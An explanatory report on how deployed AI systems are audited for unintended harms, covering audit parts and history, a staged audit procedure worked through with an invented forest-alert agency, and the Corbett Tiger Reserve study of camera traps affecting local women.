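# Auditing deployed AI systems for unintended harms: methods and obstacles

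## What an audit of a deployed AI system is

An audit of a deployed AI system is a structured examination of what the system does in use. An auditor gathers evidence about the system, compares it with stated criteria and reports how far the system meets them. The system includes the model, which is the trained program that turns an input such as a satellite image into an output such as a map of felled trees, as well as the data feeds, the software, the people and the rules that turn outputs into action. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has often bought the model from a separate developer. The system can cause harm that neither of them intended, and people seldom look for unintended harm.

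### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a general definition of an audit, which it wrote without AI in mind. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of an edition that came out in May 2026, describe an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. An audit therefore has five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, an auditor and a finding.

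An audit needs a concrete target, ideally one tied to real use, according to Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) in *AI auditing*. For example, an auditor could examine the alert system that one agency ran from January to June, but "AI in forestry" is too broad. The audit also needs criteria, which are testable statements of what the system must or must not do. They may come from a law, a contract or the deployer's own policy. The evidence must be open to checking. Because time and money are limited, it is normally a sample, which limits confidence in the result. The auditor must be independent of the work under examination, which for Birhane and colleagues means being "operationally distinct" from the team that engineered the system. To reach a finding, the auditor compares the observed situation with the expected one. At the European Court of Auditors, the European Union's public audit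 office, staff make this comparison and conclude whether the situation meets the criteria fully, partly or not at all.

Birhane and colleagues also require the assessment to aim at accountability, which ISO's definition does not. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that accountability needs a forum that can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. An audit can supply the information and a judgement on it, but somebody else usually has to impose the sanction, so even a sound audit can change nothing.

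### From housing tests to algorithms

AI auditing comes more from social science than from accounting. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to survey racial discrimination in their own communities. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large field experiments in which people went through the real process of seeking a home, so that researchers could compare the treatment of Black and white applicants. Later researchers sent written applications instead of people. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés, four to an employer, and Black applicants heard back far less often than equally qualified white ones. This design isolates a cause cleanly but covers only one stage of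 hiring. Quillian and colleagues analysed more than 100 such hiring studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

In the 2010s researchers began applying the method to software. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones (cited in Penn HCI's teaching slides on AI auditing). *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed a programme of audits of internet platforms. Its precedent was SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines owned and had arranged to list its own flights first. In 1984 a US regulator required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many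 landlords, none of them individually important, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually reaches a conclusion about one named system and its owner. Vecchione and colleagues complain that people now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

### What an audit is not

Auditing shares methods with four related practices. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) warns that people often use the terms for such practices interchangeably.

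Benchmark testing scores a model on a fixed set of examples, usually before launch. A developer might hold back a thousand labelled satellite images from training and count how many the model classifies correctly. The score measures performance under test conditions, which a developer can tune the model for. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. A benchmark can still be part of an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the word "evaluation" for the assessment run on a model during an audit.

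Monitoring is the ongoing collection of figures about a running system, generally by the people who run it. Under its 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over claims of discriminatory housing advertisements, Meta had to produce quarterly reports on its ad delivery system, which is monitoring, and an outside reviewer had to verify them against agreed metrics, which is an audit. Vadlamani and colleagues propose combining the two by having auditors watch continuously for breaches of stated limits, though somebody would still have to set the limits and judge the breaches.

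An impact assessment is a forecast of what a system is likely to do. The EU's AI Act requires one for certain high-risk systems. The assessor compares the system's probable harms with the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. An auditor can later check the forecast against what actually happened.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that something conforms to requirements, and *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the audit that comes before it. For example, vendors with fair-trade labels undergo regular audits, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, and shoppers see the outcome on the label but not the evidence. A later section covers standards for certifying AI, along with the law.

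### AI in environmental monitoring

Environmental agencies have more images and sensor readings than their staff can look at, and they use AI mainly to decide where people should look. *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk* (Orenstein, 2025), a toolkit for public bodies, gives several examples. In Bangladesh, a model finds brick kilns in satellite images, and enforcement officers use the results to choose which to inspect. Romania issues over 400,000 timber transport permits a month, each with four photographs of the load. Its 200 reviewers can't check nearly that many, but an AI system can go through them in three days. In South American forests, acoustic monitors detect chainsaws and send the location to forest managers. Japan has been testing software that traces shorelines in satellite and drone images so that prefectural governments can decide where to build breakwaters.

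In all of these cases, a person or an office acts on the output, and that action causes the benefit or damage. Orenstein acknowledges that the cases provide little evidence of whether the implementations succeeded. According to one entry, an elephant-tracking system in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh has reduced conflict between people and elephants to zero. An auditor would want to know what period this covers, who counted the conflicts, and what happened in villages where nobody had registered for the alerts.

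The forest-alert agency, a regional body that enforces forest law, is an invented example to illustrate the terms. Every week it receives new satellite images, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from an outside developer marks parcels where trees seem to have disappeared. Software removes parcels with a felling permit, ranks the rest by how serious the suspected clearing looks, and passes the list to an officer who sends out inspectors. Each parcel that stays on the list is flagged as suspected illegal clearing.

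To know whether a flag is right, the agency needs ground truth, the best available independent record of the facts. Here that is an inspector's visit and a check of the paper permit. This record is imperfect, since an inspector who arrives two months late may be unable to tell whether a chainsaw or a storm brought down the trees. Suppose the region has 10,000 parcels, the system flags 100 of them, and inspectors confirm illegal clearing on 70. The other 30 are false positives, flags where nothing was wrong. If illegal clearing also took place on 50 parcels without a flag, those are false negatives, cases the system missed.

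A false positive wastes an inspector's day and puts a landholder under suspicion, while a false negative leaves a forest unprotected. Because inspectors visit flagged parcels, the agency will discover the 30 false positives but may never learn of the 50 false negatives. Finding those requires visits to parcels the system did not flag, which an agency short of inspectors is reluctant to make.

### Why the object is the whole system

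Suppose the permit register is three months out of date. The classifier correctly detects bare ground, the software finds no permit, and an inspector visits a farmer who felled the trees legally. The agency has a false positive even though the model made no mistake, and no test of the model alone could have revealed the problem.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The manufacturer had put updated control software into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors. Aircraft makers have long had to undergo audits of how parts work together, but AI has little comparable. Among 4,259 documents, Davis and colleagues found only 58 on audits that look beyond the model to how a system's parts work together. Nearly two thirds of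 the 58 propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. They also cite Rismani and colleagues, who found that over 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3 percent target the full system.

An audit of a deployed system also covers the settings that people choose. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, the product wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have required 99 percent confidence for a match, as the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80 percent. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits are most meaningful under actual rather than optimal conditions of use. That seems right for any deployer with busy staff, since busy people leave default settings unchanged.

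Audits differ in what they examine. *Auditing of AI* (2024) distinguishes code audits, which review the source code, from functionality audits, which examine the reasons behind decisions, and impact audits, which investigate the effects of outputs. Impact audits are the most important for unintended harms, because a system can cause harm even when its code and reasoning are sound. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents a similar method, in which outsiders evaluate an AI project after the fact on sustainability and the public interest.

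### Who does the auditing

The usual labels for auditors are misleading because sources define them differently. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) count certification bodies and regulators as "third party". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* reserves that term for auditors the organisation has not hired. A certification firm that the deployer pays is therefore a third party under the ISO guidelines but "external" under the paper's definition. Asking who invited the auditor and who pays is safer than relying on the label.

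An internal team, which belongs to the organisation under audit, usually has the fullest access and can raise a problem before launch. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders trust its work less, partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organisation. A hired third party works under a contract, as the consultancy ORCAA did when it examined the video-interview assessments of the recruitment company HireVue. The contract gives the auditor some access but may also give the client a say over scope and publication, which is a conflict of interest. Regulators and public audit offices act on legal authority and can often review internal documents or logs.

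The uninvited outsider is a journalist, academic or campaign group that has no agreement and can generally only submit inputs and observe outputs. The news organisation ProPublica worked this way when it reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Gender Shades used the same approach to measure the errors of commercial face-analysis products by gender and skin tone, and three major providers then substantially narrowed the gaps. For the forest-alert agency, the outsider might be a conservation group that compares published alerts with its own field notes.

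### How wide a question to ask

Auditors also differ in how narrowly they define in advance what to look for. Bogen places AI assessments on a spectrum with four bands. In exploratory work, auditors search broadly for harms without a fixed list. In structured work, they go through a defined set, such as a catalogue of human rights. In focused work, they study one harm in depth, using interviews and observation as well as numbers. In specific work, they measure one thing against a defined metric or requirement. The breadth of an assessment is separate from the auditor's independence, since internal teams and outsiders can both do broad or narrow work.

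More exploratory audits can find things nobody foresaw. In one hospital, an open-ended study of a new AI system showed how much depended on nurses, who interpreted its recommendations and passed them on. An accuracy score would not have shown this. But exploratory audits cannot easily establish how common a harm is, and a deployer can dismiss their results as anecdotes. They also give whoever runs them a lot of freedom to avoid awkward subjects.

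New York City's Local Law 144, at the specific end of the range, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor computes an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one demographic group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Anyone can compare this ratio between tools or from year to year, but the audit will find little besides a gap in selection rates. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the same framework, Bogen calls the law poorly suited to identifying new forms of discrimination. A precise number can also mislead if the metric is a poor proxy for the harm.

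This is a problem for anyone auditing for unintended harm, because a harm that nobody foresaw is unlikely to have a criterion already. Bogen recommends using broad inquiry to find the questions for narrow tests. At the forest-alert agency, villagers might tell an auditor that inspectors keep arriving at small farms that clear old orchards, which look like forest from above. The auditor could then set a maximum share of false flags on small farms as a criterion and measure the actual share in the field. Bogen also advises deciding what result would be worrying before running the test, because a deployer who sees the number first has more room to explain it away.

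## The steps of an audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an audit procedure with five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection) and a post-audit phase. Each stage produces documents, called "artifacts", which together make up the audit report. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They wrote the procedure for a company's own audit team to use before launch.

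When a system is already in use, the auditor has evidence that a pre-launch team lacks, including complaints, logs of past outputs and accounts from people affected by the results. But the deployer must correct the system while it runs, and any delay means more faulty outputs. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the procedure for hospitals, including those with AI already in service. It distinguishes the developer, who can alter the model, from the user, who can't but controls where and how staff rely on it. The invented forest-alert agency is a user in this sense.

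### Scoping

During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm. The product team gives them its requirements and the principles it has promised to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which estimates how severe the effects could be. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want the reviewers to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

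The depth of the review depends on the stakes. Raji and colleagues imagine a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, where the worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer. They also imagine a tool that screens families for child abuse, where an error could leave a child in danger or break up a family without cause.

Liu and colleagues define the scope of an audit with two statements, one of the system's intended use and one of its intended impact. For a system that detects hip fractures, the intended use was to find the fracture and start the patient's admission, and the intended impacts included quicker surgery. The auditor also names any outcome so severe that it should never happen, as hospitals do with operations on the wrong limb.

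With a running system, the auditor can compare the stated purpose with what people actually do. The forest-alert agency bought its system to help inspectors find illegal clearing. Its auditor lists the decisions that the alerts trigger in practice:

- The software drops a parcel because the register shows a felling permit.
- The officer sends an inspector to a parcel or leaves it for another week.
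- The inspector orders the work to stop, opens a case for a fine or closes the file.
- The agency leaves parcels without a flag unvisited.
- At the end of the year, managers move inspectors to the districts with the most alerts.

Nobody bought the system to decide staffing, so nobody has checked whether alert counts are a sound basis for staffing decisions. A district may have a high count only because it has many orchards.

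### Mapping

During mapping, auditors establish who is involved and how the parts of the system fit together, still without running tests. They draw up a stakeholder map and a diagram of the system, and they keep notes or transcripts of interviews. Raji and colleagues borrow the interviews from ethnography, the close study of people at work. Interviews are useful because decisions that are each sensible locally can cause trouble in combination, and because auditors need to learn what the system's official measurements leave out.

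Their interviews are mostly with the people who build the product. For a deployed system, the auditor also has to talk to the people who work with it and the people it affects. At the forest-alert agency, inspectors can explain what they write down when they find nothing wrong. Farmers can describe what they lost because of a visit and whether they knew how to complain. The vendor can explain which landscapes its training images came from and what its last update changed. The clerk who keeps the permit register knows how late the entries are.

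The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering. A team lists the ways a process could fail, with the cause and effect of each. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the team scores each failure for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it is to detect in time, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. In a worked example for a medical AI system, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a hardware failure a risk priority number of 5, because it is rare and obvious. A model that is not robust gets 240, mainly because its errors are severe and nobody is likely to notice them.

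The forest-alert agency's list might look like this, with each score running from 1 to 4:

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses small clearings, and nobody visits | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| The classifier mistakes felled orchards for felled forest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| The officer repeatedly postpones remote parcels | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
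| Late permit entries turn legal felling into a flag | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| The satellite feed stops for a week | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The products look more exact than they are. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that the scores are only ranks, so a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2 and multiplying them has no sound mathematical basis. On the usual ten-point scales, a failure scored 3 for severity and 8 on the other two scales has the same product, 192, as one scored 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second. In the agency's table, one more point of severity would move late permit entries above postponed parcels.

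People also disagree about the scores. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that at a British radiotherapy centre, individual scores for 17 of 34 failures differed by more than five points out of ten on at least one scale. The staff settled the final scores in a meeting. Liu and colleagues therefore use the product of the scores only to decide what to look at first, and warn against treating any value as a threshold for safety. Auditors would also be wise to examine every failure with the highest severity score, whatever its product.

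### Collecting the records

For artifact collection, the auditors write a checklist of the documents that should exist, and the product team supplies them. Two of the most useful are the model card, which describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performs, and the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created and what it contains. For the imaginary photo booth, Raji and colleagues filled in a datasheet for a real collection of face images and found that about 78 percent of the people in it were 45 or younger, so an auditor would know to test older faces. If documents are missing, the auditors may have to write them or make the team do so.

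Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining a deployed system's full training data, because errors on those data often bear little relation to errors in use. Records of actual use are more helpful, but they often lack ground truth. Without it, the auditor may have to rely on complaints or incident reports and state their limits.

The forest-alert auditor asks the agency for:

- every alert from the past year, with its image, rank and model version;
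- the permit register, with the date of each entry as well as the date of each permit;
- all inspection reports, including those that found nothing;
- complaints, appeals and the officer's notes on postponed visits;
- the vendor's model card, datasheet, update history and earlier test results.

Auditors shouldn't take such records on trust. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets standards for government auditors, requires them to consider whether computer-processed data are complete and accurate, even if they extracted the data themselves. At the forest-alert agency, the auditor could compare the inspection reports with the vehicle log to find trips with no report. If inspectors tend not to file a report after a wasted trip, false positives will be missing from the record and the system will look better than it is.

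### Testing

In the testing stage, the auditors review the documents and try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that rank highest. Raji and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, in which the auditor submits inputs designed to provoke a bad output. The auditors record the results in a risk chart that rates each risk as high, mid or low by likelihood and severity.

Liu and colleagues add two methods. In exploratory error analysis, the auditor looks through known errors one by one for common features. In subgroup testing, the auditor measures performance separately for different kinds of case. The auditors used both on the hip-fracture system, which had an overall error rate of 2.5 percent. A reviewer noticed that many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditors then labelled all such cases in the dataset and found an error rate of 50 percent among them.

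The forest-alert auditor begins with the latest 100 flags, 30 of them false. Of those 30, 22 are on farms of less than five hectares, and most of the 22 show felled orchards. This pattern is tentative, since Liu and colleagues warn that patterns in small subgroups can arise by chance and need confirmation in a larger sample. The auditor and the agency first agree that no more than a third of flags on small farms may be false, then count the false flags among 600 older ones that were not used to find the pattern.

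The auditor also submits pictures of felled orchards and storm damage, using a test account so that the resulting alerts don't send out inspectors. To find missed clearings, which top the ranked list, inspectors have to visit a random sample of unflagged parcels.

### Reflection and the finding

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the expectations from scoping and update the risk analysis. They write a summary report and work with the engineers to draw up a remediation plan. A design history file contains the documents behind the main decisions, so that others can later reconstruct them.

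The report presents its results as findings. A finding can be favourable or unfavourable, according to Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson for government auditors. Its usual elements are criteria, condition, cause and effect, where "condition" means what the auditor actually observed. Auditors add a recommendation where one is appropriate. A finding for the forest-alert agency could read:

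- Criterion: No more than a third of flags on farms under five hectares may be false.
- Evidence: Inspectors found no illegal clearing behind 132 of 240 flags on such farms (55 percent), compared with 54 of 360 elsewhere (15 percent).
- Cause: The classifier mistakes orchards for forest. Orchards account for 96 of the 132 false flags, and the classifier flagged 17 of 20 test pictures of felled orchards. The vendor's datasheet lists no orchards among the training images. Late permit entries explain the other 36.
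- Consequence: Inspectors made 132 fruitless trips to small farms, and some farmers had to stop replanting while they waited for a decision.
- Remedy: Starting this week, the officer checks each small-farm flag against the land-use map and telephones the permit office before sending anyone. The vendor retrains the classifier with orchard images within six months, and the auditor then repeats the count.

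Auditors need separate evidence of what caused a harm because the remedy depends on the cause. If late permits had explained most of the false flags, retraining the classifier would have cost money and changed little.

### Correcting a system while it runs

In the post-audit phase, the organisation decides whether to go ahead, changes the design and tracks whether staff carry out the changes. If the system hasn't launched yet, the organisation can delay it. Raji and colleagues suggest that the photo-booth company could retrain its model on more varied faces before launch, and that the child-abuse project might stall or end.

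A deployer whose system is already running has to decide what to do right away. Developers can retrain the model, change the threshold for raising a flag or revise the instructions for use. Users can add human checks, exclude some kinds of case or withdraw the system, though Liu and colleagues point out that sudden withdrawal can do harm too. If the forest-alert agency switched off its alerts, the whole forest would go without weekly monitoring. A higher threshold would spare some farmers but miss more illegal clearing. If the agency excluded small farms, anyone who wanted to clear forest illegally would know where to do it. An extra check by the officer takes some time each week but has none of these drawbacks, so it is the best stopgap while the vendor retrains the model.

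Liu and colleagues also describe hard-stop thresholds, which are minimum performance levels that the parties agree on in advance. If the system falls below one, the deployer takes it out of use immediately. For example, the forest-alert agency might return to its old patrol schedule in any month when more than half of all flags prove false. Without such a rule, managers would have to argue about whether to stop when stopping was most awkward.

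The report should go to people with the authority to act on it, as the trade magazine Internal Auditor advises. In this case, those people are the agency's director and the vendor. Other agencies that use the same classifier should also be told about the orchards, since they may not have an officer who checks.

### What carries over from older fields

Much of this procedure comes from older kinds of audit. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a manual for auditing the controls on federal information systems, has planning, testing and reporting phases, each with its own documentation. Raji and colleagues drew on aviation, medical devices and finance.

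Aviation contributed failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and the design checklist. A checklist can become a box-ticking exercise, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions. An auditor will learn more by asking "How do you find out that a permit is missing from the register?" than "Is the register up to date?" Commercial aviation has about one accident per two million flights, a record that took decades of joint safety work by manufacturers, airlines and regulators as well as the forms. An agency that copies only the paperwork shouldn't expect a similar record.

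Medical device rules tie the depth of scrutiny to intended use, an approach that also suits AI. A forest classifier that illustrates a public atlas needs less scrutiny than the same classifier used to send inspectors to people's farms. Device makers also keep a design history file and continue to watch for safety problems after a product goes on sale. Hospitals' own AI doesn't always get the same attention. *State of the AI* reports that one radiology group, set up in 2019 to develop and deploy algorithms, began monitoring them in earnest only in 2024.

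As accounting became automated in the 1950s, financial auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". They began to audit the systems directly only after the scandals of the 1970s. An AI auditor who examines the agency's paperwork but never the classifier would repeat that mistake. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that external financial auditors get broad access to a company's internal records and keep them confidential. It also cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which regularly inspects drug makers and publishes the results. AI audits, by contrast, are mostly ad hoc.

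Older audits rely on a stable design with written requirements, an approach that is harder to apply to AI. Aircraft engineers can trace a part back to the requirement it serves, but nobody can reliably do this for the millions of numbers inside a trained model. Developers also revise AI quickly, and a change to one input can alter the model's behaviour everywhere. Manheim and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should examine how an organisation builds and changes its systems as well as the current product. Their main example is ChatGPT, whose underlying models and modes of use changed completely in less than a year. A written procedure for auditing a forest classifier that is updated once a year should stay useful for longer.

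### Harms that nobody listed

A fixed procedure may find only the harms its designers imagined, and hospital research offers some evidence of this. Shebl and colleagues asked two teams at English teaching hospitals to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

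Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong. Still, the teams overlooked a common way for the process to fail even though they understood it. A researcher who spent two weeks on the wards recorded the same main steps that they had mapped. The method also gives inconsistent results. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, summarises a study in which separate groups analysed the same process and reached different conclusions about what could go wrong and how badly.

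The best reply is to begin with an open-ended search for harms and test afterwards, which is much easier with a deployed system. The omitted doses were already in the hospitals' incident database, so a team that had read it first would have known to list them. Somebody also found the weakness in the hip-fracture system by looking through the errors without a fixed list. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends starting with the people who might get hurt and asking them, along with experts in the field, how it could happen. Raji and colleagues' procedure allows for this in its interviews and "what if" questions, but an auditor in a hurry can easily reduce those to a formality. A contract that fixes every criterion on the first day prevents it entirely, so the deployer should let the auditor add criteria after the interviews.

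Even then, discovering a harm depends on somebody having noticed it. Complaints would lead the forest-alert auditor to the orchards, because farmers object when an inspector arrives for no good reason. Villagers who lose their forest without an alert may not know that the system exists and are unlikely to complain about it, so the auditor has to go there and ask them.

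## What counts as an unintended harm

An unintended harm is a setback to people or the environment that the deployer did not intend, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. A setback is always relative, so an auditor who reports a harm has to state the baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise.

### Harm compared with what

An auditor can compare a running system with no system at all, with what the deployer did before, or with the best alternative available. The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose the auditor of the invented forest-alert agency estimates these figures for the period in which inspectors made 132 fruitless trips to small farms:

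| Arrangement | Fruitless visits to small farms | Illegal clearings found |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts as they ran | 132 | 414 |
| No system | 0 | 0 |
| The old road patrols | 200 | 150 |
| Alerts plus a check against the land-use map | 40 | 410 |

With no system, small farmers would have had none of the 132 pointless visits that the alerts caused, but nobody would have found any illegal clearing. The alerts caused 68 fewer such visits than the old patrols. The agency could have avoided 92 of the 132 visits by adding a map check to the alerts, with almost no additional harm to the forest.

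An agency whose old methods were bad will naturally prefer to have its AI system compared with them. That comparison is a fair way to judge whether buying the system was an improvement, but it is little help in deciding whether the agency should change anything now. For that, the auditor needs to compare the system with the best alternative. The alternative should be something another agency already does or that somebody has costed, since any system looks harmful next to an imaginary perfect one. A sensible auditor reports both comparisons and chooses them before seeing the figures.

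Some people can also end up worse off even when the total harm falls. The old patrols kept to the roads, so the net reduction of 68 visits might combine 150 fewer near the roads with 82 more in the hills, where no inspector used to go. The hill farmers would then be worse off, and the relief of people in the valley wouldn't compensate them.

Deployers often lack the records for such a table. Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, is unsure whether its drones and thermal-camera towers work better than foot patrols, according to Mongabay India's *Privacy concerns rise as wildlife surveillance tech watches people* (2023). South Africa's Kruger National Park dropped its anti-poaching drones after a one-year trial. If nobody measured how well the earlier practice worked, nobody can say what benefit a later harm was traded for.

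### Four routes to harm

A system can cause harm through a wrong output, through an accurate output that somebody uses unfairly, through misuse by staff or outsiders, or merely by being deployed.

Wrong outputs from a weather model can endanger people. Somebody has to see a hailstorm or tornado to report it, so reports cluster around cities and roads. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2022) warn in *Why we need to focus on developing ethical, responsible, and trustworthy artificial intelligence* that a model trained on these reports might predict too many storms in cities and too few in the countryside, where people could then go unwarned. They also cite a measured case, in which a model that forecast sunlight across Oklahoma made larger errors in the state's Panhandle because its training data contained little Panhandle weather.

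Accurate output from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves in front of them, caused trouble in Kyrgyzstan. They photographed armed men where hunting was forbidden. The Snow Leopard Trust, the conservation group that ran the cameras, was legally required to give the images to the authorities, and the local community lost its annual conservation bonus. Mongabay India reports that Koustubh Sharma, the trust's science director, later wondered whether anyone had properly warned the people concerned. One defence of the penalty is that a shared bonus gives neighbours a reason to discourage poaching, but this works only if they know that a photograph can cost them the money. Funding decisions can do similar damage on a larger scale, as a later section explains.

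Both outsiders and staff can misuse a system. McGovern and colleagues show a map from mPing, a service that collects weather reports from the public, on which somebody had entered false wind reports that traced the border of Alabama. At the forest-alert agency, an officer could demand a bribe to remove a farm from the list. At Corbett, a researcher documented in unusual detail both misuse by staff and harm from the mere presence of monitoring.

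### The Corbett Tiger Reserve study

*The Gendered Forest* (2024), by the social scientist Trishant Simlai and colleagues, examines how women use the reserve's forests and how monitoring technology has changed that. Simlai did 14 months of fieldwork, from October 2018 to December 2019, and interviewed about 270 people. The work covered 21 villages, according to ETV Bharat's *Silence Of Women Is The Hidden Cost of Conservation In Corbett* (2024). The study concerns camera traps and drones in general and does not report an AI error.

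Corbett has one of the world's largest tiger populations, and the forest department uses camera traps to count the animals. Women from nearby villages have a legal right to collect firewood and grass there. Many also go to get away from violence or drinking at home, and to talk, smoke or sing in ways their villages disapprove of. The singing also warns tigers and elephants that people are coming.

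When the women notice a camera, they fall silent. They don't know whether it takes photographs or video, can hear them, or who will look at the result. Down To Earth's *Wildlife camera traps monitoring local women altering how they experience forest* reports that some told Simlai they avoid the cameras by going deeper into the forest, where thicker vegetation makes it easier to walk into an elephant. Others have stopped going into the forest. In 2019 one woman said that fear of the cameras was driving her into unfamiliar places, and in 2024 a tiger killed her. Her death is consistent with the account, but one case can't establish that the cameras caused it, and interviews can't show whether attacks have become more common.

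Some of the harm was deliberate. In 2017 a camera photographed an autistic woman from a marginalised caste as she relieved herself, and forest workers shared the picture in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. Dawn's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024) reports that one villager told the researchers people then burned every camera trap they could find. A ranger said staff had reported a couple to the police after a camera caught them together. Staff also flew drones over women from the Van Gujjar herding community, who dropped their firewood and ran.

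The drone team asked the headman's permission before flying over villages of mostly privileged castes. In marginalised villages, it arrived unannounced and sometimes falsely told people that the drones could recognise faces and were linked to their identity cards. Some staff told Simlai that the aim was to create an "atmosphere of terror", a phrase Mongabay India quotes.

The cameras also benefited some people. Many local men approved of them because their wives came home sooner, and some asked to see pictures of their wives. When one woman's husband beat her, she ran in front of a camera, and he didn't follow. Simlai thinks the technology is valuable for conservation and does not want it banned. He told Mongabay India in a 2025 interview that the press had sensationalised the findings and that his paper never uses the word "spy".

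The reserve disputes the account. Its field director, Saket Badola, called the allegations "absurd" in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women* and said the cameras and drones are used only for wildlife management. The state's wildlife chief told ETV Bharat in *'We Feel Free In Forest But...'* (2024) that the study did not suggest misuse, although he had opened an investigation. A general statement about what the equipment is for doesn't address specific reports of what staff did in the field, some of which came from the staff themselves.

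An accuracy test would have found none of this. Suppose Corbett had used a classifier to sort its photographs into tigers, elephants and people, and an auditor had checked 1,000 of them against labels made by hand. The picture of the woman would have counted as a success if the classifier labelled it "person". A classifier that scored 100 percent would also have made it quicker for a guard to pull out every picture of a woman. The test would miss people who take another path to avoid the cameras. A camera with a flat battery produces no output to test, but it frightens people just as much as a working one. One woman described a neighbour who had walked past a camera while smoking and was lucky that it turned out to be inactive.

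### Intention, foresight and consent

Whether the harm from the drone flights was unintended depends on whose intention counts. The rangers meant to frighten the women, but if the department wanted only to track wildlife, the deployer did not intend the harm. If managers knew about the flights and let them continue, it becomes hard to call the harm unintended. An auditor therefore can't rely on the equipment's stated purpose and has to find out who gave the orders, who knew and what they did about it.

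An unintended harm can still be foreseeable. In the University of Cambridge's 2024 announcement of the study, Simlai said that "nobody could have realised" how badly the cameras would affect women's mental health. That may be true of the singing, but it's less convincing for the photographs. In 2012 a hidden camera in an Austrian forest had caught a politician having sex, and scientists on several continents had found naked or defecating people among their wildlife pictures. Rosaleen Duffy, a conservation scholar at the University of Sheffield, told the AFP news agency that she was surprised only by conservationists who expect technology to operate in a social vacuum. An audit report should include both foreseeable and unforeseeable harms. Foreseeability matters when judging the deployer, who has a weaker excuse for a harm that had already happened elsewhere.

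Errors also differ from ethical lapses, which are failures to treat people as they are entitled to be treated and can occur even when every output is correct. An error is an output that disagrees with ground truth, and better data or a better model may fix it. In their list of what can go wrong with environmental AI, McGovern and colleagues separate missing consent to data collection from faulty data and faulty models. The baseline matters less for ethical lapses too. If a village never agreed to cameras, the department can't justify installing them on the grounds that the old patrols were ruder.

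Sharma and colleagues published a checklist for camera traps in 2020. They advise researchers to seek consent from communities that have jurisdiction over the land, explain the cameras' purpose and the legal consequences of being photographed, and avoid opportunistic use of pictures of people. Mordecai Ogada, a Kenyan ecologist, regards requests for consent as "cosmetic" because he thinks nobody would agree to strangers placing a camera around their home. He wants researchers to keep camera traps off community land altogether.

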